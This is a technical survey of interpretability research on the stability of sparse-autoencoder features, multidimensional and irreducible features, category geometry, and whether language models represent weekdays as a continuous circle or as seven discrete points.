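If a dictionary lists the features a network really has, training it again should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize average similarity. An entry counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

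By this measure, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for a layer of the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their entries. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Both figures are far higher than chance would produce. But even when nine Pythia dictionaries were trained from different seeds, about 35% of the entries in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

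Each training run misses some entries that people could interpret. One unmatched entry, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a one-sentence description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew and as more entries could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders that penalise total activation agreed more across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

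Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. They matched entries between runs by decoder direction alone, and allowed several entries to match the same one. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most entries recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Those that recurred in at least 95% of runs accounted for most of the reconstruction. Removing entries that recurred in at most 5% of runs harmed reconstruction much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. The unstable entries also tended to respond to surface patterns. Automatic descriptions of them mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable entries.

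Dictionary entries can be unstable because the activations have no natural axes. If activation vectors fill a plane evenly, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe them no better than the same pair turned by 45 degrees. The plane is then a property of the network, but the axes a dictionary learns within it depend on the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this when they saw that unstable entries from different runs occupied similar subspaces. By their measure, however, unstable entries spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, so some of the overlap would occur by chance.

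### Splitting and composing

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its entries. Bricken and colleagues found that an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three entries in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. If every increase in size produced finer entries, no size would be the right one.

Leask and colleagues examined this by adding entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Adding an entry with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was missing information as well as being coarser. Adding an entry that did have a close counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including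 one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

The larger dictionaries had a different problem, in that they seem to have combined simple features into compounds, as in the blue square example. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of one dictionary, which rewrote each direction as a sum of about four parts from a list of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. These parts resembled entries from small dictionaries.

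The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so an entry such as Einstein may contain something that its parts don't. Still, Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. They recommend choosing a size to suit the task, and they are unsure whether a correct set exists.

### The atomic theory

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues replied that a correct set could exist and still produce much of this variation. They start from the postulate

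f(x) = Az(x),

where x is now a text and f(x) its activation vector. A is a matrix with M columns, each a direction of length 1, and z(x) lists the M feature values for that text. No value is negative and at most K of them are non-zero.

A must also be well behaved, which means that for some fixed γ above zero,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero values. The reason for 2K is that if two texts had different feature values but the same activation vector, the difference v between their two lists would have at most 2K non-zero values, and Av would be zero. The condition rules this out, so an activation vector determines its feature values.

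From this, Peng and colleagues proved a uniqueness theorem and checked it in the proof-checking language Lean. Suppose another well-behaved dictionary also rebuilds every activation vector exactly. It needs at least K active entries. If it has fewer entries than A, it needs at least 2K active entries for some text. If it has the same size and the same K, it is A with its columns in a different order. They therefore call the columns of A *atoms*. The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more entries at a time.

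They give an everyday analogy for the result. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save space by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree".

The theorem requires richness, which means that every set of K atoms must occur together with strengths that vary freely. More exactly, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces may contain all the combinations of strengths that occur. In the blue square example, if blue and square always have strength 1, every blue square is at (1, 1), and one entry can replace two. If their strengths vary independently, blue squares fill a region of the plane, and one entry can rebuild only those on a single ray.

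Richness is hard to satisfy. If K is 2, it requires even red and blue to occur together, although a plain coloured shape has only one colour. Strictly, no real model satisfies it when K is at least 2, because a model accepts only texts of limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines. The theorem describes an ideal case, but real models may come close enough for it to be informative. The theorem gives no reason to prefer separate entries for two concepts that always occur together at fixed strengths.

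### Why small dictionaries might still find atoms

In practice, dictionaries are probably much smaller than M and rebuild activations only approximately. The second result, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common. A dictionary with m entries recovers atom i if

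pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The result assumes that the dictionary uses the right K and is close to optimal, and that no atom always brings another with it. A larger m makes T(m) smaller, so growing dictionaries should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. Two runs could disagree about rare atoms and still agree about common ones.

The theorem guarantees that a dictionary recovers only a small number of atoms. If the share of texts containing the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², that number grows as the square root of m, the number of dictionary entries. For 4,096 entries, it is some constant times 64. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

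A third theorem covers hierarchies, in which a broad feature is active whenever a narrower one is. A large enough dictionary should then have entries that are active on the right texts for both levels. But the narrower feature no longer has a unique direction. Suppose music has direction (1, 0), jazz has direction (0, 1), and a jazz text has the value 2 for music and 1 for jazz, which gives (2, 1). We get the same vector if jazz contributes (−0.5, 1) and the value for music is 2.5:

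2.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 1) = (2, 1).

This works for every jazz text if we add half of the text's jazz value to its music value. Both versions are active on the same texts, so even under this theory, a concept that implies another can have a definite meaning without a definite direction.

The theory also offers an explanation for splitting. Suppose "pet" is active whenever "dog" or "cat" is. A dictionary with only one entry for these three atoms learns a mixture of them, which Peng and colleagues call a *molecule*. With two entries, it learns the molecules "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single entry is active for all pets. With three, it can learn a separate entry for each atom. The broad entry should therefore disappear as the dictionary grows, then return as it grows further.

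### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on embeddings from two models, Gemini and Nemotron, each of which turns a whole text into one vector. They used about 90 million texts for each model. They counted two dictionary entries as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 72.6% of entries for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. The share was lower at the other sizes for which they also trained a dictionary with a second seed. The table gives the results for Gemini.

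| Entries in the dictionary | Matched with the same size, different seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 512 entries, the dictionaries trained from the two seeds are nearly the same, yet about 40% of their entries are missing from at least one larger dictionary. Small dictionaries therefore reliably learn some entries that larger ones lack, which fits the idea of molecules. At 32,768 entries, almost half have no match even in a dictionary of the same size trained from the other seed, so the seed may account for much of the apparent effect of size at that scale.

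To test whether entries depend on the training texts, researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on five different collections. Any two dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions along which vectors vary most, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

For hierarchies, they looked for entries that matched word prefixes, places and species. On average, entries for both broad and narrow categories were most accurate in the two largest dictionaries. Some broad entries disappeared and returned as predicted. In the dictionary with 512 entries, one entry was active on 96% of the words starting with "ab" and on most other words starting with "a". With 2,048 entries, its closest counterpart covered only 24% of the "ab" words, and a separate entry covered most of the rest. With 131,072 entries,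 a broad entry again covered most of them, at 95%. The drop in coverage disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many entries at once as the largest, so splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active entries.

That is a possible reply to Leask and colleagues. Their GPT-2 dictionaries all used about 35 to 44 entries at a time, whatever their size. If that was too few, the larger dictionaries would have learned compounds such as Einstein even if separate atoms existed. Retraining the dictionaries with more active entries would test this.

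### How far persistence supports the postulate

These results count against the view that dictionary entries are mere by-products of size, seed and data. They are weaker evidence for the postulate that *every* activation vector is a sparse sum of atoms, because some entries would also persist across dictionaries if a model stored only its most common features as fixed directions and everything else in some other way.

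The missing matches don't refute the postulate either, since the theory attributes them to rare atoms and molecules. The theory predicts that many entries persist, without specifying a number. A figure near zero would have been evidence against it, but it isn't clear that 40% would have been. Peng and colleagues found that common entries persist more often than rare ones, as the recovery principle implies. But training provides more examples of common patterns, so common entries might be more stable even without atoms. The comparison with principal components changes the method but keeps the same vectors. A better test would apply the same autoencoders to artificial vectors with similar overall statistics but no atoms, and measure how many entries persist.

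The theory also requires the right K (the number of active entries), which nobody knows for a real model. When Peng and colleagues raised K from 32 to 128 in the dictionaries of 4,096 entries, persistence fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron.

The postulate also excludes exact opposites. If a and −a were both columns of A, setting both of their values to 1 would produce the zero vector, which the condition on A forbids. Yet autoencoders often learn nearly opposite pairs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists these pairs among the obstacles to proving that independent runs must find the same dictionary. Moving the zero point can let one direction replace the pair, but the correct set of directions would then depend on where zero is.

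Finally, the tests covered only embedding models, not the token-by-token activations of a language model. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test. The 75% reappearance rate that Gerasimov and colleagues measured in GPT-2 is encouraging, but they varied only the seed, and the theory's main prediction is about what still appears when the dictionary grows.

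## When is a subspace one feature and not a bundle of directions?

Infinitely many pairs of directions describe the same plane, which may be why some dictionary entries differ between training runs. If a network stores "in French" along one axis of a plane and "favourable" along the other, only one pair matches its features. If it instead stores the months as a circle in that plane, no pair matches, and the plane itself is a better candidate for the feature. A researcher who finds activations varying within a plane needs a test to distinguish these cases.

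### Reducible features

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some set, and call it active on those inputs. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift turns the list into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions. The feature is *separable* if a and b are statistically independent. It is a *mixture* if it combines parts that don't occur together, so that b stays at a fixed value on some of the active inputs while a varies. A feature that is neither is irreducible, and counts as a single multidimensional feature.

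Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of places, and their example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, with one axis per breed. (Real latitudes and longitudes aren't quite independent. A city at the longitude of Mexico City is almost certainly in the northern hemisphere.)

Exact independence is rare in real data, so two indices measure degrees of reducibility. The separability index uses mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Suppose half of all texts are French, half are favourable, and the two properties are unrelated. With each property coded as 0 or 1, a quarter of the texts lie at each of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the mutual information between the coordinates is 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, it rises to 1 bit, because the first coordinate now shows whether the second is zero. The index is the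 lowest mutual information over all rotations, which here is 0, so the plane holds two features.

The mixture index is the largest fraction of active inputs for which some vector v and constant c make v·f + c almost zero, where f is the feature's list of numbers. "Almost zero" means within a tenth of the root-mean-square value of v·f + c. *Notes on Geometry Papers* gives the example of a plane in which 60% of active inputs use one axis and 40% use the other. Setting v = (0, 1) and c = 0 gives zero for the 60%, so the index is about 0.6. The separability index could miss this case because the coordinates are dependent: an input on one axis must have zero on the other.

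A circle is irreducible. Its first coordinate limits the second to at most two values, and rotating the axes doesn't change this because a circle looks the same from every angle. If the points are evenly spread around the circle, even the best straight band contains only about 22% of them. The table compares three artificial point clouds with the weekday plane from GPT-2.

| Points | Mixture index | Separability index (bits) |
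|---|---|---|
| Artificial mixture | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Artificial separable feature | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Artificial irreducible feature | 0.18 | 2.68 |
| Weekdays in GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

### Looking for irreducible planes

Researchers need candidate subspaces before they can apply the indices. Engels and colleagues found circles in groups of similar dictionary entries, and such groups can supply the candidates. To test why this works, Engels and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on points from a single artificial circle. An autoencoder with two entries had to use both on every point, which gave a sparsity penalty of 1.93. One with ten entries spread them around the circle and used only a few at a time, which lowered the penalty to about 1.27. An irreducible plane should therefore appear in a large dictionary as a cluster of entries with similar decoder directions, and the individual directions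 in it have no special status.

They scored 1,000 such clusters from GPT-2, averaging each index over the planes formed by successive pairs of principal components. Most clusters scored below 0.2 bits on separability and above 0.4 on the mixture index, which suggests they were bundles. In a ranking that combined both indices, the weekdays came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the indices put the months 105th.

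The indices are more useful for ranking clusters than for judging any one of them. Engels and colleagues treated 0.26 as a sign of a mixture in another artificial example, but considered 0.48 low for the weekdays because typical clusters scored higher. They couldn't explain why so few of the high-scoring clusters were interpretable. There may be few such features, they may have more than two dimensions, or the clustering may miss them.

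Even when the test clearly finds that a subspace is reducible, it may not identify the parts. A round, bell-shaped cloud is separable along every pair of perpendicular axes, so it counts as two features, but the test doesn't determine which two. The independent parts may also differ from the variables the network uses. Suppose the warmth and formality of reviews lie on perpendicular axes, have bell-shaped distributions with equal variance, and tend to rise together. The independent axes are then at 45 degrees to both, so each mixes warmth with formality. Reviews in which the two were unrelated would give a different answer for the same network. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and involves no interventions.

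### Superposition with subspaces

Engels and colleagues replace the single directions in the 2022 formula with subspaces, which gives

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers and Vᵢ is a matrix with one column for each number. Their revised superposition hypothesis holds that activation vectors are sums of this kind, with many more features than dimensions, few of them active at once, and each one irreducible. The subspaces must also be almost orthogonal, which means that the dot product of any unit vector in one subspace with any unit vector in another is at most some small δ in absolute value.

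No axes within a subspace are special, because rotating the columns of Vᵢ and rotating fᵢ to match leaves their product unchanged. We can still expand each product into one-dimensional terms, so the new formula can't represent any activation vectors that the old one couldn't. The hypothesis is stricter because it requires each feature to be irreducible.

Features with more dimensions take up more room in activation space. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of almost orthogonal subspaces can still grow exponentially with the dimension of the space, but the exponent they could guarantee shrinks with the square of the features' dimension. If that guarantee is close to the true limit, a network can fit far more features by storing each in as few dimensions as possible. The upper limit they proved is much higher, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

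### Categories as polytopes

A category such as "kind of animal" needs several dimensions because it has several alternatives. In the 2023 theory of Park and colleagues, concepts had directions but no lengths. Their 2025 paper gives features such as "is an animal" a length, so they can be added and subtracted.

The length of the animal vector comes from a requirement on steering. Adding the vector at the final layer should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "cat" and "dog", so the output vectors for "cat" and "dog" must have the same dot product with the animal direction. Park and colleagues proved that this dot product must then have the same value, b, for every animal word, and that with a suitable choice of origin it is zero for every other word. They use b as the vector's length.

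A category is then a polytope whose corners are the vectors for its values. Mammal, bird and fish form a triangle, and adding reptile makes a tetrahedron. The theory also predicts that a broad concept's vector is orthogonal to the differences among the narrower concepts under it, because making the output more about animals shouldn't favour birds over mammals. For example, if animal is (2, 0, 0), mammal is (2, 1, 0) and bird is (2, 0, 1), then bird minus mammal is (0, −1, 1), whose dot product with animal is zero.

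Under the test of Engels and colleagues, a category represented as a polytope is a bundle of directions. If words are equally divided among the four corners of a tetrahedron, a plane through three corners contains 75% of them, so the mixture index is at least 0.75. The polytope describes how the vectors for mutually exclusive features are arranged, but a circle of months can't be divided into such features without losing its shape.

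Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words scored close to 1 on average, as predicted, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0, so the result depends on what the words mean. In a steering test, adding a plant-to-animal vector changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and the log-odds between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. These changes can be calculated from the output vectors alone, so the steering test adds little independent evidence.

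### How much of the geometry is automatic?

Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that chance alone also produces the polytopes. A random vector almost never falls inside the polytope formed by a few others, so even categories of random objects form polytopes.

Orthogonality can also follow from the word lists. Suppose three unrelated words have the output vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and we call them a category. Their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Now suppose we call the first word a subcategory. Its vector minus the average is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the dot product of that difference with the average is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. This invented hierarchy has the predicted geometry because one list contains the other and the words' vectors are orthogonal.

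Park, the 2025 paper's first author, agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new baselines. One gave each concept a randomly chosen parent, and the cosines were then far from zero. Lee and colleagues consider this comparison largely trivial. If a child vector c and a random parent r are orthogonal and equally long, subtracting r from c is enough to make the cosine between c − r and r equal to −0.71.

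The shuffled vectors are a better baseline. They were also orthogonal when the word lists were nested, as the critics would expect. Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's list no longer lay inside the parent's. The shuffled cosines moved to around −0.2, while the real ones stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that some of the orthogonality comes from meaning, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the polytopes.

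Park also disputed the critics' finding that joy and sadness were orthogonal, because their plot was not based on an estimated vector for joy. Using their word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between the two, so they are not quite orthogonal, but they are not opposites either.

Geometry can reflect a hierarchy of meanings without a special mechanism for hierarchies. Words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. Nava and Wyart (2026) use this in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* to derive that the main axes of variation should separate broad branches first and finer ones later. They found this pattern in both simple word vectors and Gemma-2B's output vectors.

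Their theory also gives a clear example of the problem with planes. An axis that separates plants from animals is followed by two axes of equal variance, one separating flower from tree and the other bird from fish. Because the variances are equal, principal component analysis may return this pair or any rotation of it. The mixture index can distinguish the original pair from its rotations. In an idealised version, flower and tree lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), bird and fish at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the broader words organism, plant and animal at (0, 0). Each axis passes through five of the seven words and no other line passes through more than three, so the plane is a bundle of two contrasts.

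### Interventions on a subspace

To find out how a network uses a subspace, researchers can run it on two inputs and transplant part of one activation vector into the other:

x_new = x − Px + Px*,

where x and x* are the two activation vectors and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. If the output changes to the one for the second input, the subspace contains what the network needed to tell the inputs apart. In some versions, researchers also set everything outside the subspace to its average, so that other copies of the information can't interfere.

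Copying a single coordinate from one activation into another can show whether a plane is one feature or two separate directions. If one axis represents French and the other represents a favourable opinion, replacing the first coordinate changes the language and leaves the opinion alone. But if the plane represents the months as points on a circle, copying the first coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which represents no month.

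The researcher usually chooses the number of dimensions beforehand. For their weekday experiments, Engels and colleagues chose two. They trained a probe to place the days on a circle, using the five directions along which the activations varied most. If the chosen subspace works, it is sufficient under the conditions of the test. But a smaller one might also work, and a subspace that is too large can work while also carrying unrelated features.

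In an appendix, Engels and colleagues consider a definition that addresses this. A subspace *represents* a variable for a set of prompts if replacing its contents on one prompt with those from another always produces the other prompt's answer. It is *minimal* if no lower-dimensional subspace does the same. The whole activation space always represents the variable, so the dimension is informative only for a minimal subspace. A variable is multidimensional if its minimal subspace has more than one dimension. They didn't adopt this as their main definition because it requires choosing a task, which rules out an open-ended search for features. The number of dimensions can also depend on the task. One direction might be enough to tell whether a day falls on a weekend, even if adding days requires two.

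In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) chose the dimension by performance. They learned linear maps from the middle-layer vectors of items such as "Osaka" to those of their parent categories, such as "Japan". They tried maps of different ranks (the number of independent dimensions a map uses) and compared how well each recovered the parent and how often edits changed the model's answer. The method worked best at about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models with 3,000 to 5,000. That range is for a whole domain with hundreds of categories, such as places, so it doesn't estimate the size of any one feature.

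### Reversing the vector

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) directly tests whether a single direction is enough. The researchers added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model never reported one when nothing had been added. Of 500 concepts, it detected 242 at least 32% of the time. The researchers classed these as successes and the rest as failures.

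Suppose the model reports an injection whenever the added vector v has a high enough dot product with some direction r. The threshold must be above zero, since adding nothing triggers no report. For two concept vectors A and B,

r·(A − B) = −r·(B − A),

so at most one of these differences can exceed the threshold. The researchers tried both differences for 1,000 pairs of successful concepts and 1,000 pairs of failed ones. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of the successful pairs and 3.2% of the failed ones.

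This rules out a single direction with a single threshold, but not a single line, because a model that responded to large scores of either sign would also react to both differences. Other experiments make a single line unlikely. The researchers split each concept vector into a component along the mean difference between successful and failed concepts, and a remainder. Replacing the component in successful concepts with one from a failed concept lowered detection from 66% to 39%. Replacing the remainder instead lowered it to 44%, although this should have had no effect if only the mean difference mattered. They also found three directions, orthogonal to the mean difference and to each other, that triggered detection with either sign.

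The mechanism appears to combine many directions. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features each respond to their own kind of disturbance. Together they suppress a smaller group of later features that make the model answer "no" by default. Removing any small set of the early features has little effect, but in runs with an injection, removing the top 200 later features cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

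## Is the weekday circle a continuous ring or seven separate points?

If a network places the weekdays in order around a circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday might represent something, such as the hours of the night. The network would then store a continuous position in the week. Alternatively, it might store only seven points, with nothing meaningful between them. In that case, seven one-dimensional features, one per day, could represent the weekdays, and the circle, the best-known counterexample to the idea that every feature is a direction, would be a much weaker one.

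### Calendar sums

After finding the circles in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found similar ones for days and months in Mistral 7B. They then looked for a task that uses these circles and chose questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and seven durations give 49 questions, and the month version has 144.

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
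| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the sums.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues used their probe that places the days on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and so on. In a question about Monday, they wrote Friday's coordinates into the activation vector at the day's token and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector with one from a question about Friday. The two coordinates therefore contained nearly all the information about the day that later layers used.

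The plane from the dictionary entries also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the log-odds of the new answer over the old one averaged 2.58 with the fitted probe (odds of about 13 to 1) and 2.01 with the dictionary's plane (about 7 to 1). At layer 6, the fitted probe had no useful effect, but the dictionary's plane still gave 2.32. Engels and colleagues also substituted points inside and outside the circle, and found that the model's top answer depended on the angle. That test can't settle whether the circle is continuous, because recording only the top answer divides any plane into sectors, one for each day.

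Engels and colleagues noticed that ordinary weekday activations cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. In the plane from Mistral's dictionary, "weekend" also fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. These words are weaker evidence, since "weekend" names two days, not a moment between them, and the average of the vectors for Saturday and Sunday would fall in the same place.

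### A smooth curve through seven averages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether moving around the circle changes a model's behaviour smoothly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activations at layer 28, near the end of the network. They averaged them over all questions with the same correct answer, so their circle represents the day the model is about to name, not the day in the question. They then connected the seven averages in a loop with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces.

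They built a second loop from the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to the seven days and to everything else, and fitted a curve through these averages. Most of the probability goes to the correct day and much of the rest to its neighbours, so the outputs also form a ring. Distances along the two curves matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53.

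In a steering experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability passed steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they followed a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. This may be because, on a circle of radius 1, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where no day is much closer than the others. Adding a growing multiple of the mean difference moves the activation along a straight path, so this method can reach Thursday and still give odd results on the way.

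The outputs also stayed closer to the output curve when the activations followed the activation curve (an average distance of 0.34) than when they followed straight lines (0.93). Wurgaft and colleagues then searched for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve. The paths they found resembled the fitted activation curve more than they resembled a straight line.

These results show that steering along the curve works well for moving between days. They are weaker evidence about whether the points between days mean anything, because both curves pass through only seven averages and the fitting procedure fills in the rest. An output "close to the curve" between Monday and Tuesday is therefore close to another interpolation, not to anything the model produced on its own. The steering also took place a few layers before the output, in a task whose answers are weekdays. At that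 stage, an activation partway between two answers could easily split the probability between them, whatever the earlier layers represent.

### Steps and spokes

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) fitted the same kind of curve at layer 2, near the start of the network. It used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and steered the activation at the weekday's own token. After such a sentence, the seven weekday names together get about 2% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% after an arithmetic question, so the task doesn't force the model to choose a day.

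In Llama-3.1-8B, equal movements around the curve barely changed the outputs and later activations near each weekday, but changed them sharply between weekdays. The response resembled a staircase with seven steps, and the contrast grew from one layer to the next. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, which agrees with Wurgaft and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues also repeated the comparison on the earlier study's arithmetic questions. Steering the named day at layer 2 produced a staircase, and steering the answer at layer 28 did not. These two interventions differ in token as well as layer, so depth may not fully explain the result.

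They then measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. They measured it across the plane, from the centre of the circle to 1.6 times its radius. Sensitivity had seven minima around the circle, one at each weekday, and the regions of low sensitivity ran outwards from the days like spokes. The table shows the models' sensitivity between the days divided by their sensitivity at the days.

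| Direction of the tiny change | Llama | Mistral | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction unrelated to weekdays | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect is large only along the curve. For all directions combined, the difference is 12% in Llama and almost nothing in GPT-2 XL.

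Earlier studies found that activations from real inputs often lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, so Gupta and colleagues interpret the seven minima as a sign of seven separate states. They acknowledge that researchers don't fully understand what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies naturally occurring activations. They also tested whether the pattern arose because the weekday names were possible outputs. When they excluded those names, the peaks shrank, but all seven remained.

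The steps alone don't rule out a continuous representation. A network could store an exact position in the week at layer 2 and round it to the nearest day in later layers, which would produce much the same response. The stronger test is whether any real input produces an activation between two days.

### What might lie between two days?

If the weekday circle is continuous, time of day is the obvious candidate for what varies between one day and the next. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that paired clock times with weekdays, and found that the clock time varied mainly along one axis while the weekday circle lay in a separate plane, at 88 degrees to that axis. Within the plane, early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had seen. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very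 rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle measured time continuously, the 24 hours of a day would spread over about 51 degrees, or 26 degrees either side of the middle.

The small shifts also had almost no effect on the model's predictions. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday up to halfway towards its neighbour along the curve. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Changes of the same size along the difference between "late" and "early", excluding the part that ran along the curve, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore represents the time of day in a form that steering can change, but mostly outside the weekday circle.

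A position between two days could also reflect uncertainty about which of them is correct. If the network averaged the two candidates, an even split between Monday and Wednesday would land at Tuesday's angle but at 0.62 of the circle's radius, so within the plane it would look like a weaker representation of Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the wording from full commitment to one day, through an even split, to full commitment to the other. The activations at the final full stop stayed near the spoke of one of the two days and moved inwards as uncertainty grew. At an even split, their distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than at full commitment. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the fitted circle's radius, while the angle from the nearest spoke barely changed.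 When the wording favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke. The test is weakest for neighbouring days, such as Monday and Tuesday, because their spokes were too close together to separate the groups cleanly.

To look for anything else that might fill the gaps between weekdays, Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 passages of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. At first the days overlapped, because activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart. The researchers then made seven versions of each passage, differing only in the final weekday, and subtracted the average activation of the seven from each version's activation. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

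The subtraction removes any shift that affects all seven days equally, but it would not remove a rotation. If some passages had implied "late in the day" and turned every weekday towards the next, the effect would still have been visible. However, the search could not have found words like "weekend", which Engels and colleagues had seen between two days in Mistral, because every passage ended in the name of a weekday.

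Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so their activations may be especially likely to form separate groups. A continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. The high sensitivity between days might also be specific to the fitted curve, since another path between the same averages could pass through activations that the network handles more smoothly. Gupta and colleagues kept the curve used by Wurgaft and colleagues to test how researchers interpret such curves.

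### How text can produce a circle

The days may form a circle even if nothing lies between them. One explanation is that nearby dates appear together in text more often than distant ones, and that this alone can produce a circle.

Four seasons are enough to show how. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons before and after it, and 0 with the opposite season. We want four vectors whose dot products equal these similarities. One solution, rounded to two decimals, is

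winter (0.71, 0, 0.71), spring (0, 0.71, 0.71), summer (−0.71, 0, 0.71), autumn (0, −0.71, 0.71).

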